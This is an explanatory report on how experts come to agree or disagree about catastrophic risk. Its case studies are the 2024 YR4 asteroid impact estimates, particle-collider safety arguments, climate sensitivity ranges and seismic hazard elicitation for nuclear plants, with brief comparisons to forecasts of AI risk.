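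A list of asteroids and their orbits gives experts a different basis for agreement from a base rate, because they don't have to argue about which past impacts belong in the reference class. But the list is much less complete for smaller objects. NASA counts 11,373 known asteroids over 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 more have not been found.

### A 3% chance of impact

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and astronomers soon calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimate rose for weeks to about 3% in February 2025, then fell sharply within days.

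A one-dimensional example explains the rise. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know an asteroid's path only roughly, so its possible positions on a date years ahead form a long, thin strip. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 km long, every position along it is equally likely, and Earth lies inside it. Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, covers 1.3% of the strip, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. New observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 km. The chance of impact rises to 3.2% if Earth is still inside the strip and falls to zero if it isn't. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave the public much the same explanation when its own estimate reached 2.8%.

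A rise like this is no reason to expect another. Before the new observations, there was about a 40% chance that Earth would still be inside the shorter strip, so the estimate after them would average 40% of 3.2%, or 1.3%, the same as the original estimate. An astronomer who expected the estimate to be higher tomorrow, on average, should already have raised it today. When the estimate for 2024 YR4 was 3.1%, there was a 97% chance that it would eventually fall to zero.

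The real impact probabilities for asteroid 2024 YR4 changed much like those in the example. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gives 1.2% for 27 January, 3.1% for 18 February and 0.004% for 23 February. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the observations behind these numbers. Telescopes about two metres wide provided crucial data while the probability was rising. The full moon then prevented new observations from 9 to 15 February, after which the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed larger telescopes. Their measurements in the second half of February narrowed the range of possible positions until Earth was outside it.

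The Moon was still within the range of the asteroid's possible positions. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 4.3%, according to the Associated Press's *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026), and the numbers that de Wit and colleagues published give roughly the same figure. Along one axis measured from Earth, the asteroid's predicted position was 269,000 km away, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it was actually between 257,870 and 260,500 km away on that axis. A normal distribution puts 4.2% of its probability in that range.

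In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again, when it was far too faint for any ground-based telescope. The new data changed the prediction to 280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km, which left the nearest edge of the band 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues conclude that the asteroid will miss the Moon, and they rule out any impact with Earth in the next hundred years.

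### Three centres and one set of observations

NASA, ESA and an Italian service called NEODyS each used their own methods to calculate the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that their first estimates, about 0.05%, were within 20% of one another. Around 21 January, NASA's estimate was 0.5%, ESA's was 0.99% and NEODyS's was 0.89%, so the highest was about twice the lowest. At the February peak, NASA's was 3.1%, ESA's was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%, and the highest was only 1.35 times the lowest.

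The teams had worked to bring their estimates closer together, meeting on 22 and 23 January to find out why they differed. According to Farnocchia, who did the calculations for NASA, they discussed timing errors, how much weight to give each observation, and which outliers to reject. They decided that minor differences were acceptable but that the 1% threshold for an international warning "should be crossed at the same time". All three estimates crossed it on 27 January.

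This was sensible, since governments would not have known what to do with a warning from two centres out of three. In December, a small difference between the estimates had already led ESA and NEODyS to rate the asteroid 1 on the Torino scale, the public scale of impact hazards, while NASA rated it 0. But this coordination means that the date on which the estimates crossed 1% is not evidence that three independent calculations matched. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by the three centres, describes the results as independent and closely aligned. That is a fair description of the methods but less fair of the data, because the centres used the same observations and had discussed at length how to weight them.

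The fall in the three estimates from about 3% to 0.004% in five days is much better evidence that the data determined them. If the asteroid had really been heading for Earth, a meeting could not have produced that fall, because the next observations would have shown the mistake.

The centres also shared strict rules about which observations to exclude. Astronomers searched old images for earlier sightings of the asteroid, which can make an orbit much more precise, but they rejected doubtful ones because a sighting of the wrong object would have skewed the prediction. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, later reported faint candidate sightings in images from 2016. If these are genuine, the asteroid will pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the centre of the Moon. They published this while the official chance of a lunar impact was still about 4%. Webb's data gave a distance of 22,900 ± 800 km, about one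 standard deviation away. Nobody has confirmed the 2016 sightings, and astronomers may have to wait until the asteroid returns in 2028 to do so. Still, two different sets of images leading to nearly the same distance is stronger agreement than three centres analysing one set.

### What astronomers still dispute

Estimates agree less closely for small asteroids than for large ones. Tricarico estimates that there are about 400 million near-Earth asteroids down to a few metres wide, while other models go as high as a billion. For objects down to about 10 metres, *NEOMOD* finds fewer than Harris and Chodas did in 2021. Most asteroids of this size explode in the atmosphere, and the larger airbursts can do serious damage. The 2013 airburst over Chelyabinsk, Russia, came from an object about 20 metres wide. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people. Fireball records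 provide a check on the estimates, and Tricarico's impact rate for small asteroids fits those records well.

Some published averages are inconsistent with each other. FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*, which relays figures from NASA, reports that an object the size of a football field hits Earth every 2,000 years. Farnocchia gives 5,000 years for an object about two-thirds as wide, but smaller objects should hit more often.

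The damage is harder to estimate than the chance of impact. During the alert, astronomers estimated that 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres wide. At the same density, an asteroid at the top of that range has 11 times the mass of one at the bottom, so the size of the explosion was very uncertain. Webb later narrowed the width to 60 ± 7 metres.

For the largest impacts, the death toll is the main unknown, because nobody has observed such an impact. FOX Weather also gives an interval of a few million years for an object large enough to threaten civilisation, several times longer than the table's interval for 1 km objects. Both figures can be right if it would take an asteroid several kilometres wide to threaten civilisation. Most of the deaths would probably come from failed harvests after dust and soot blocked the sunlight, so the total would depend on how dark it got, for how long, and how well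 countries shared their food. Craters provide little evidence about any of these. Forecasters in the tournament disagreed about nuclear winter for similar reasons, and two astronomers with the same list of orbits could easily disagree about the chance that an impact kills a tenth of humanity.

### Agreement without a precedent

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek, in a published comment on the collider's safety, mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it would produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, which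 are positive, and might absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the question, and he and three other physicists reviewed the collider's safety.

Their report, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gives theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist and that RHIC could not make them if they did. It also makes an argument from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space:

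1. Some cosmic rays are heavy nuclei with at least as much energy as the collisions in RHIC.
2. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they have been hitting heavy nuclei in its surface for billions of years.
3. If such collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet, it would have consumed the Moon long ago.
4. The Moon is still there, so these collisions produce dangerous strangelets extremely rarely or never.

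The last step applies the rule of three to a huge number of trials. If n natural collisions have caused no disaster, a collider that produces m similar collisions has a total risk of at most about 3m/n. If the Moon had undergone a billion times as many collisions as the collider will ever produce, the bound would be 3 in a billion. RHIC's own record is almost useless by comparison, because 25 years without a disaster only give an upper bound of 12% a year, and nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

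Jaffe and colleagues use similar reasoning about a second fear, that a collision might change empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything. Cosmic rays would be far more likely than a collider to trigger this change, and it has not happened. The researchers dismiss the third fear, black holes, by calculating how weak gravity would be in RHIC's collisions.

### Kent's criticism

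The argument depends on natural collisions being enough like artificial ones. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, looked for ways they might differ. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break apart as it passes through the rock. At RHIC in New York, two nuclei meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest. A fragile strangelet might therefore survive in the collider but not on the Moon. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first posted in 2000 and published in 2004, points out that the early risk bounds required assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move, how they interact with nuclei and how stable they are.

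Kent did not think RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. He divided the scenario into five conditions: stable strange matter exists; it can have a negative charge; RHIC can produce it; a strangelet survives being slowed down; and it then sets off a runaway reaction. He accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) added that the gaps in the cosmic-ray argument do not affect the theoretical ones.

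Kent also objects that the bounds were not low enough to be reassuring by themselves. He quotes a claim, based on one of them, that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If this means at most one expected disaster in that time, ten years of running would carry a risk of up to 1 in 50 million. With 6 billion people alive in 2000, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born. No regulator would approve a physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 members of the public. An upper bound is not an estimate, and the real risk may well be zero, but confidence in that has to come from the theory rather than the bound. Kent notes that the RHIC reviewers later revised their paper to say they were not attempting to decide what bound would be acceptable.

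The physicists disagreed about how much the evidence from cosmic rays proved, but they largely agreed that the collider was safe. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the problem of speed in a 2008 paper on black holes and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at CERN, near Geneva. They assume, contrary to standard theory, that the LHC can make microscopic black holes and that these don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would make them too, but those black holes could move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival proves little. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see very old ones.

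### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the chance of disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, although physicists had not published any figure for black holes at the LHC. The paper objects that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula, with the LHC as their test case. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

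P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

An expert who calculates the risk of a catastrophe X has calculated P(X | A), the risk if the argument A is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Suppose P(X | A) is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed risk, and it would still be about one in a million if the claimed risk were 10⁻⁴⁰.

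The weak point in this calculation is P(X | not A). An experiment isn't necessarily dangerous because its safety argument is flawed, and no observation shows how dangerous it would be in that case. If a second expert thinks the risk given a flaw is only one in a billion, her total is one in a billion, even if she agrees with the first about everything else. The two resemble Experts A and C from the start of the report, whose disagreement a quiet record could not settle. Physicists who all call the risk negligible may therefore assign it very different probabilities.

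Adding a second argument helps more than making the first one more precise. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand when both fail, the second part of the sum drops from one in a million to one in a billion. The safety case for RHIC has some of this protection, because Kent's doubts about cosmic rays don't affect the theory of strangelets. But the protection is incomplete, since the same four people made both arguments and a deep mistake in particle physics could undermine both.

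The formula also matters for asteroids once the estimated risk is low enough. A one in a thousand chance that the calculated orbit of 2024 YR4 was badly wrong could hardly change an estimate of 3%. But when the estimate had fallen to 0.004%, the same chance of error, with a 3% risk of impact if the orbit was wrong, would have added 0.003% and nearly doubled the total. Astronomers could reduce that doubt by observing the asteroid again. When de Wit and colleagues did so in February 2026, it was half a standard deviation from the position predicted from the old orbit. Physicists cannot make the same check on a strangelet that probably doesn't exist, and many people think AI risk has no comparable theory to check.

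## Climate sensitivity: how a long-standing range narrowed

Climate scientists have a well-tested physical theory and a long record of measurements, the two things that helped astronomers agree. Yet their range for how much the Earth warms when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles was 1.5 to 4.5 °C in both 1979 and 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues narrowed the range considerably in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), which put a 66% probability on 2.6 to 3.9 °C.

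Climate sensitivity strongly affects the probability of a catastrophe, though it is not itself that probability. The same rise in carbon dioxide would eventually cause three times as much warming at the top of the old range as at the bottom. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save the world an average of $10 trillion, if governments made the best possible use of the information.

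### What climate sensitivity measures

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the climate has settled. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, so the Earth warms until it again loses as much heat as it gains. If a doubling traps F extra watts per square metre, and each degree of warming increases the heat loss by L watts per square metre, the sensitivity is

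S = F / L.

With round numbers of F = 4 and L = 1.33, the Earth warms by 3 °C.

L is hard to estimate because it combines several feedbacks. A warmer planet radiates more heat, which raises L. Two other feedbacks lower it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The effect of clouds is the hardest to estimate because they both trap heat and reflect sunlight.

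Dividing by L makes high sensitivities harder to rule out than low ones. If L falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the sensitivity rises from 2 to 2.5 °C, but an equal fall from 1.2 to 0.8 raises it from 3.3 to 5 °C.

Scientists also have to agree on what "eventually" means. The standard definition holds ice sheets and vegetation fixed, and a full climate model takes more than 1,000 simulated years to reach equilibrium. Sherwood and colleagues instead extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In long simulations, the equilibrium figure for a doubling averages only 6% higher than theirs, though they put an uncertainty of 20% on that difference. They suspect that vague or inconsistent definitions made some earlier estimates look further apart than they were.

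### The same range in 1979 and 2013

The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report after the meteorologist Jule Charney. According to Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*, Charney led a meeting of about ten scientists who put the most probable warming "near 3℃ with a probable error of 1.5℃". They did not say how likely the range was to contain the true value.

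In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range in its Fifth Assessment, but this time called it "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. Defining the word was progress because people use such words very differently. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* reports that when members of a scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude.

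Scientists may repeat a range for decades because they agree about how much they don't know, or because nobody wants to be the first to change a familiar number. *Boundary objects* explains that the early range summarised the results of different climate models. In 1995, the IPCC's chair presented it to governments at their first climate conference as one of his main messages. By then, any expert whose own estimate was very different would have known about the difference.

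### Interviews with individual scientists

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Interviewing them separately can reveal disagreement that a joint statement hides. Granger Morgan and David Keith published an elicitation study of climate scientists in 1995. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, summarises the results and describes how researchers usually conduct these interviews.

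The interviewer visits the expert's office and asks for the highest and lowest plausible values first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer then suggests a more extreme value and asks what could cause it. An expert who can think of an explanation may widen the range. Researchers usually publish the experts' names but not who gave which answer, which reduces the pressure to conform.

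All but one of Morgan and Keith's experts largely agreed on climate sensitivity. They disagreed far more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. CCSP notes that scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely. The experts had much the same physics and data for both questions, so the published range may partly explain their agreement on climate sensitivity. The temperature difference may also be harder to predict, and the results cannot separate these explanations.

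Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues later interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010). All 14 said clouds contributed most to their uncertainty about future warming. Their probability distributions for that warming varied so much that some experts' interquartile ranges (the middle half of each distribution) did not overlap. For two such experts, there is a level of warming that one gives at least a 75% chance of exceeding and the other gives no more than 25%. That is a serious disagreement between specialists in the same field, but it is small compared with the hundredfold differences over AI.

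After fifteen years of research, most of the 14 experts were still not persuaded that high sensitivities were unlikely. The IPCC's range implies about a 17% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C, if a third of the probability lies outside the range and is split evenly between the two ends. Ten of the experts put the chance higher. Most of the 14 also expected another 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

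Even these wide distributions may be too narrow. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* argues that standard interviews can understate how unsure experts are about climate sensitivity. An expert who has to give a single probability distribution can't show that she has little confidence in it.

Morgan's slides also explain why showing experts more evidence doesn't always change their answers. He often brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and adjusts. More often, the expert knows the result but gives it little weight. Experts who have read the same papers disagree about which ones to believe, for example because they doubt how another group calibrated its instrument.

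### Three ways to estimate one number

Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined three kinds of evidence. The first comes from studying the feedbacks with satellite and other modern observations and detailed models of processes such as cloud formation. Adding up the feedbacks gives L, which determines the sensitivity.

The second kind is the warming since the nineteenth century. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* uses part of this record to make a simple estimate. In the 40 years after Charney's meeting, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and the world warmed by about 0.66 °C, which implies a sensitivity of about 2.5 °C. This is consistent with the 1979 estimate, but the check is rough because the oceans are still warming and carbon dioxide is not the only influence on the climate. Aerosols, fine particles from sources such as coal smoke,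 have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount.

Suppose the world has warmed by 1 °C and is still gaining 0.6 watts per square metre. If greenhouse gases and aerosols together trap an extra 2.6 watts, the warming has offset 2 of them, so L is 2 and the sensitivity is 4/2 = 2 °C. If the aerosols cool the planet more and the total is only 1.6 watts, L is 1 and the sensitivity is 4 °C, even though the measured warming is the same. A century and a half of temperature measurements therefore did little on their own to settle the sensitivity. CCSP describes a 2001 study by Andronova and Schlesinger that ran a simple model 80,000 times to match temperatures since 1856 and found a 90% interval of 1.0 to 9.2 °C.

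The third kind of evidence comes from ancient climates, especially the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. If lower greenhouse gases and larger ice sheets reduced the heat the Earth retained by 8 watts per square metre, equivalent to halving carbon dioxide twice, a sensitivity of 3 °C would have made the planet 6 °C colder, and 5 °C would have made it 10 °C colder. Sherwood and colleagues consider the actual cooling strong evidence against sensitivities above 4.5 °C. However, RealClimate (2020) points out that scientists have to reconstruct both the temperatures and the size of the ice sheets, and that a cold planet may respond slightly differently from a warm one.

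To combine the evidence, the team took each possible sensitivity and asked how probable the observations would be if that value were true. This probability is called the likelihood. Their calculation is approximately

p(S | all evidence) ∝ p(S | feedbacks) × p(warming record | S) × p(ancient climates | S),

where the first factor already includes a prior. Multiplying means that a sensitivity has to fit all three kinds of evidence reasonably well to keep a high probability. The team gives a simple example: if one kind of evidence shows that the sensitivity is above 3 °C and another that it is between 0 and 4 °C, together they put it between 3 and 4 °C. The two ranges look very different, but they don't contradict each other.

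Sherwood and colleagues found a sensitivity below 2 °C difficult to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The table compares their result with the earlier ranges.

| Assessment | Range | Probability of being inside |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Not stated |
| IPCC Fifth Assessment, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, main calculation | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 66% |
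| Sherwood and colleagues, limits across robustness tests | 2.3 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |

The main calculation cuts the width of the range from 3 °C to 1.3 °C. The robustness tests, which used different priors and allowed for errors that are hard to quantify, cut it only to 2.2 °C and leave the top of the range unchanged. The experts who in 2010 predicted modest progress were therefore too pessimistic if the main calculation is right, and roughly correct otherwise.

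The top of the range matters most for catastrophic risk, but the evidence has done more to rule out low sensitivity than high sensitivity. The main calculation has a 95th percentile of 4.7 °C, which leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. In the robustness tests, the 95th percentile is as high as 5.7 °C.

### When the evidence shares its errors

Multiplying the likelihoods is fully justified only if the three kinds of evidence are independent. If three studies each estimate a sensitivity of 3 °C, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the combined 66% range depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

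| Relationship between the errors | Combined 66% range |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4 to 3.6 °C |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 2.2 to 3.8 °C |
| Identical | 2.0 to 4.0 °C |

If the errors are identical, the second and third studies add nothing. If the errors are partly related, combining the studies still helps, but a team that treats the errors as independent will report too narrow a range.

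For their main calculation, Sherwood and colleagues assumed that learning the true cooling effect of aerosols since the nineteenth century would not change how they interpreted ancient climates or present-day feedbacks. This seems reasonable, since the ice-age evidence doesn't rely on modern pollution. Their use of large climate models to help interpret all three kinds of evidence is more worrying, because a mistake that many models share, perhaps about clouds, could push all three estimates in the same direction. The team acknowledged this danger and avoided taking the strength of key feedbacks from the models unless they could check it against other evidence.

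Past measurements in physics give some reason to be cautious about any narrow range. Morgan shows that for more than two decades, the error margins on the recommended values for the speed of light excluded today's best value. The people who set those margins were measuring something much simpler than the climate and had presumably tried to allow for hidden errors.

Marvel and Webb, two members of the 2020 team, call climate sensitivity "stubbornly uncertain" in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025). They argue that any analysis of it involves unavoidable subjective decisions about how far to trust each reconstruction, which model connects it to sensitivity, and which prior to start from. They propose a way to combine the choices of many experts, with their judgements stated openly as priors. This would make it easier to see whether a narrow range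 comes from the evidence or from the particular people who assessed it. Sherwood and colleagues had already warned that the evidence was not strong enough to make the prior irrelevant.

### Models that spread apart

The latest generation of climate models gives a wider range of sensitivity estimates than the one before, with a higher upper end. *Solar cycle as a distinct line of evidence* notes that models have become more sensitive as they have included more of the relevant physics. Adding a process can widen the spread between models because each modelling group may represent it differently. Over the same period, the IPCC narrowed its own range between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* attributes this narrowing to an unprecedented combination of different kinds of evidence.

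The range could narrow while the models spread apart because scientists had stopped using the models' spread to measure their uncertainty. The early range mostly described what different models produced. Sherwood and colleagues used models mainly to work out what observations to expect at each sensitivity. A model with a sensitivity of 5.5 °C may be useful for this even if that sensitivity is probably wrong.

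The simple theory of the Earth's balance of heat helped scientists agree because it let them use temperatures from satellites, thermometers and the ice age to estimate climate sensitivity. It gave Charney's group a best estimate of about 3 °C, which is still inside the range. The range narrowed 41 years later, partly because there were more thermometer readings. Sherwood and colleagues credit the agreement between largely independent kinds of evidence, a better understanding of feedbacks, and more confidence in how to combine that evidence.

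A narrower range doesn't necessarily mean that experts agree more, however. The 25 scientists published one distribution, which doesn't show how much they would have differed if interviewed separately. CCSP gives an example in which the difference was large. Researchers asked 24 specialists how strongly aerosols affect the Earth's balance of heat, and compared the answers with the IPCC's 90% range from 2007. Thirteen gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven gave an upper limit above it. CCSP concludes that the IPCC's range may have been too narrow. Repeating Zickfeld and colleagues' interviews would be a better test of whether climate scientists now agree more than they did in 2010.

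### Forests and ice sheets

Experts agree less about the consequences of warming than about warming itself. In a 2001 study that CCSP describes, forest ecologists estimated how a climate with doubled carbon dioxide would change the amount of carbon in forests. In several cases they disagreed about whether it would rise or fall.

Ice sheets are a more serious problem for estimates of catastrophic risk, because a rapid collapse would raise sea level much faster than steady melting. The usual definition of climate sensitivity leaves them out, so a narrower range for sensitivity does little to reduce uncertainty about how quickly they would respond. Nobody has measured the collapse of a large ice sheet, so glaciologists cannot test their models of one as directly as climate scientists can test a forecast of warming.

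In the late 2000s, Keith and the glaciologist Shawn Marshall interviewed leading specialists about sea-level rise. CCSP reports that the first eight responses suggested the IPCC had been even more overconfident about sea-level rise than about aerosols. This is thin evidence, because the responses were few and preliminary, and Keith passed them on privately. But it fits a broader complaint in *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome and can exclude or play down the extreme ones. A panel can agree on the most likely rise in sea level while its members disagree widely about the chance of an ice-sheet collapse.

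## Earthquakes and volcanoes: combining experts when records are short

In the 1980s, two research groups estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. They worked from much the same evidence, but for most plants their mean estimates were so far apart that other researchers spent several years trying to find out why.

Unlike AI catastrophes, earthquakes and eruptions have left a record, but it is too short to show how often the rare, violent events that matter most for safety happen. Engineers might want a reactor to withstand any shaking with an annual probability above 1 in 100,000. If a site has gone 300 years without shaking that strong, the rule of three implies only that its annual probability is below about 1%, a limit a thousand times higher. Experts therefore have to use judgement to estimate the probability, and someone then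 has to combine their different estimates into one number.

### Two studies of the same power plants

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one of the studies for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, did the other. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how each group used its experts. Livermore covered 69 sites and questioned its experts individually, using separate processes for where and how often earthquakes start and for how strongly they shake the ground. EPRI put its geoscientists into teams to assess the sources of earthquakes. For the shaking, it used a weighted mix of models that its own analysts had developed.

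Experts who agree on how often a fault produces earthquakes can still disagree about the risk, because they may expect different amounts of shaking. Suppose a fault near a plant produces a magnitude-6 earthquake once in 1,000 years, and 1% of those earthquakes would shake the plant dangerously hard. The annual chance of dangerous shaking is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Another expert may accept everything about the fault but think that shaking weakens less with distance, so that 10% of the earthquakes would be dangerous. Her estimate would then be 1 in 10,000, ten times higher.

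The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians differed much less. One extreme answer can cause this. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 1, 2, 3 and 5 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 100 in 100,000. The median is 3 and the mean is 22, and the fifth expert contributes 90% of the mean. A second panel that answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have a mean of only 3 but the same median, so comparing medians would show no disagreement between the panels.

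Livermore had an expert similar to the fifth one, identified only as AE5 in *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a Department of Energy standard. Livermore recognised in 1987 that AE5's ground-motion model could largely determine the upper end of its range of results, particularly for plants built on rock. Critics questioned how AE5 had used measurements from the western United States to build a model for the east. But according to the same document, EPRI may have underestimated the uncertainty about ground motion, so Livermore's mean may have been too high, EPRI's too low, or both.

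The Department of Energy's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Draft New Production Reactor Probabilistic Seismic Hazard* (1992) compares both groups' models with measurements from eastern earthquakes. Several of the models fit, and more data might have settled which was right, but there were not enough.

Regulators could avoid much of the problem by using the median. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 199*, guidance from the early 1990s set the reference level for new plants at a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000. In a study of a laboratory in Princeton, Savy, who worked at Livermore, also recommended using the median for design. The median is stable because it doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. In the example, it would still be 3 if the fifth expert had answered 10,000. This stability helps a regulator who needs a consistent standard, but the expected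 damage depends on the mean. Someone who thinks the fifth expert has a 20% chance of being right should estimate the annual probability at 22 in 100,000 rather than 3.

### A committee on procedure

In 1993 the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the dispute between the two studies. The committee decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method, and did not investigate which study had made which mistakes.

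Its best-known conclusion is that such differences come from procedure rather than earth science. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Budnitz and his colleagues state the conclusion without qualification in their abstract, but elsewhere they write that differences in both the inputs and the procedures were important, and that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation. The committee also chose not to look for the errors in either study, so it could hardly have measured how many of them were procedural.

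The committee's complaints about earlier studies are more convincing. Experts had too little time to question one another face to face, and often did not see what their answers implied before the analysts finalised them. Organisers decided in advance to weight everyone equally, whether or not that made sense. Some experts felt their answers had disappeared into a "black box", and it was unclear who was responsible for the final result.

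SSHAC's remedy begins by separating jobs that experts had often combined. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert knows a set of data, such as the geological map of a nearby fault. An evaluator listens to the proponents and judges how much credence each model deserves, including any of their own. An integrator then combines everything into one probability distribution and takes responsibility for it. The amount of work depends on how much the question matters and how controversial it is.

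| Level | How the integrator gathers expert views |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews published work and weighs the competing models |
| 2 | Also talks to the scientists who proposed them |
| 3 | Also brings those scientists together to debate |
| 4 | Leads a panel of experts, each of whom evaluates all the models |

A single study can use different levels for different questions. Budnitz and colleagues imagine engineers who need to know the earthquake risk to a large bridge in Illinois, where geologists disagree about how often great earthquakes happened in prehistory. The engineers might hold Level 3 workshops on that question and rely on published work for everything else.

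### Agreement about what the field believes

SSHAC distinguished four things that experts might agree on: a single model or value, a probability distribution for that value, a distribution that represents their panel, and a distribution that represents the whole scientific community. The committee aimed for the last because it seemed the easiest to achieve. It did not expect the experts to agree on the best model.

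In a Level 4 study, each expert first gives her own estimate and her uncertainty about it. She then estimates what the wider community of specialists would conclude if they had all seen the same data and heard the same arguments. The integrator treats the panel as a sample of that community.

The committee tried out parts of this in workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts chose different models when each could use only one. But when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

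These two results are compatible, because experts can favour different models and still make similar forecasts. If one expert gives two models weights of 55% and 45%, and a colleague gives them 45% and 55%, their forecasts will be almost the same. Some of the disagreement in the earlier studies may have arisen because people were asked to defend a favourite. The disagreement in the 2022 tournament was different, because the forecasters already gave probabilities and these were still far apart.

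Experts can also agree more easily about their community's views than about the earthquakes themselves. Two geologists can agree that 70% of their field prefers one model while disagreeing about whether the field is right. A regulator may reasonably want to know what the field thinks, but experts' agreement about that is not independent evidence about earthquakes. Experts can also misjudge their colleagues. In the tournament, participants with strong concerns about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

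The committee was at least open about this, and it warned integrators against pressing people into a consensus that none of them held. A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that choosing experts carefully and running their discussions skilfully improves the result. That message is sensible but much less novel than the elaborate system of roles and levels.

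### What to do with an outlier

An earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout a large region of the northern United States. Equal weighting would have given his view a large influence on the panel's mean. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of the committee's work, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) suggest asking how many other specialists share such a view. If the expert himself agrees that only one in a hundred would, his opinion should get a weight of 1% rather than the 20% it would get on a panel of five.

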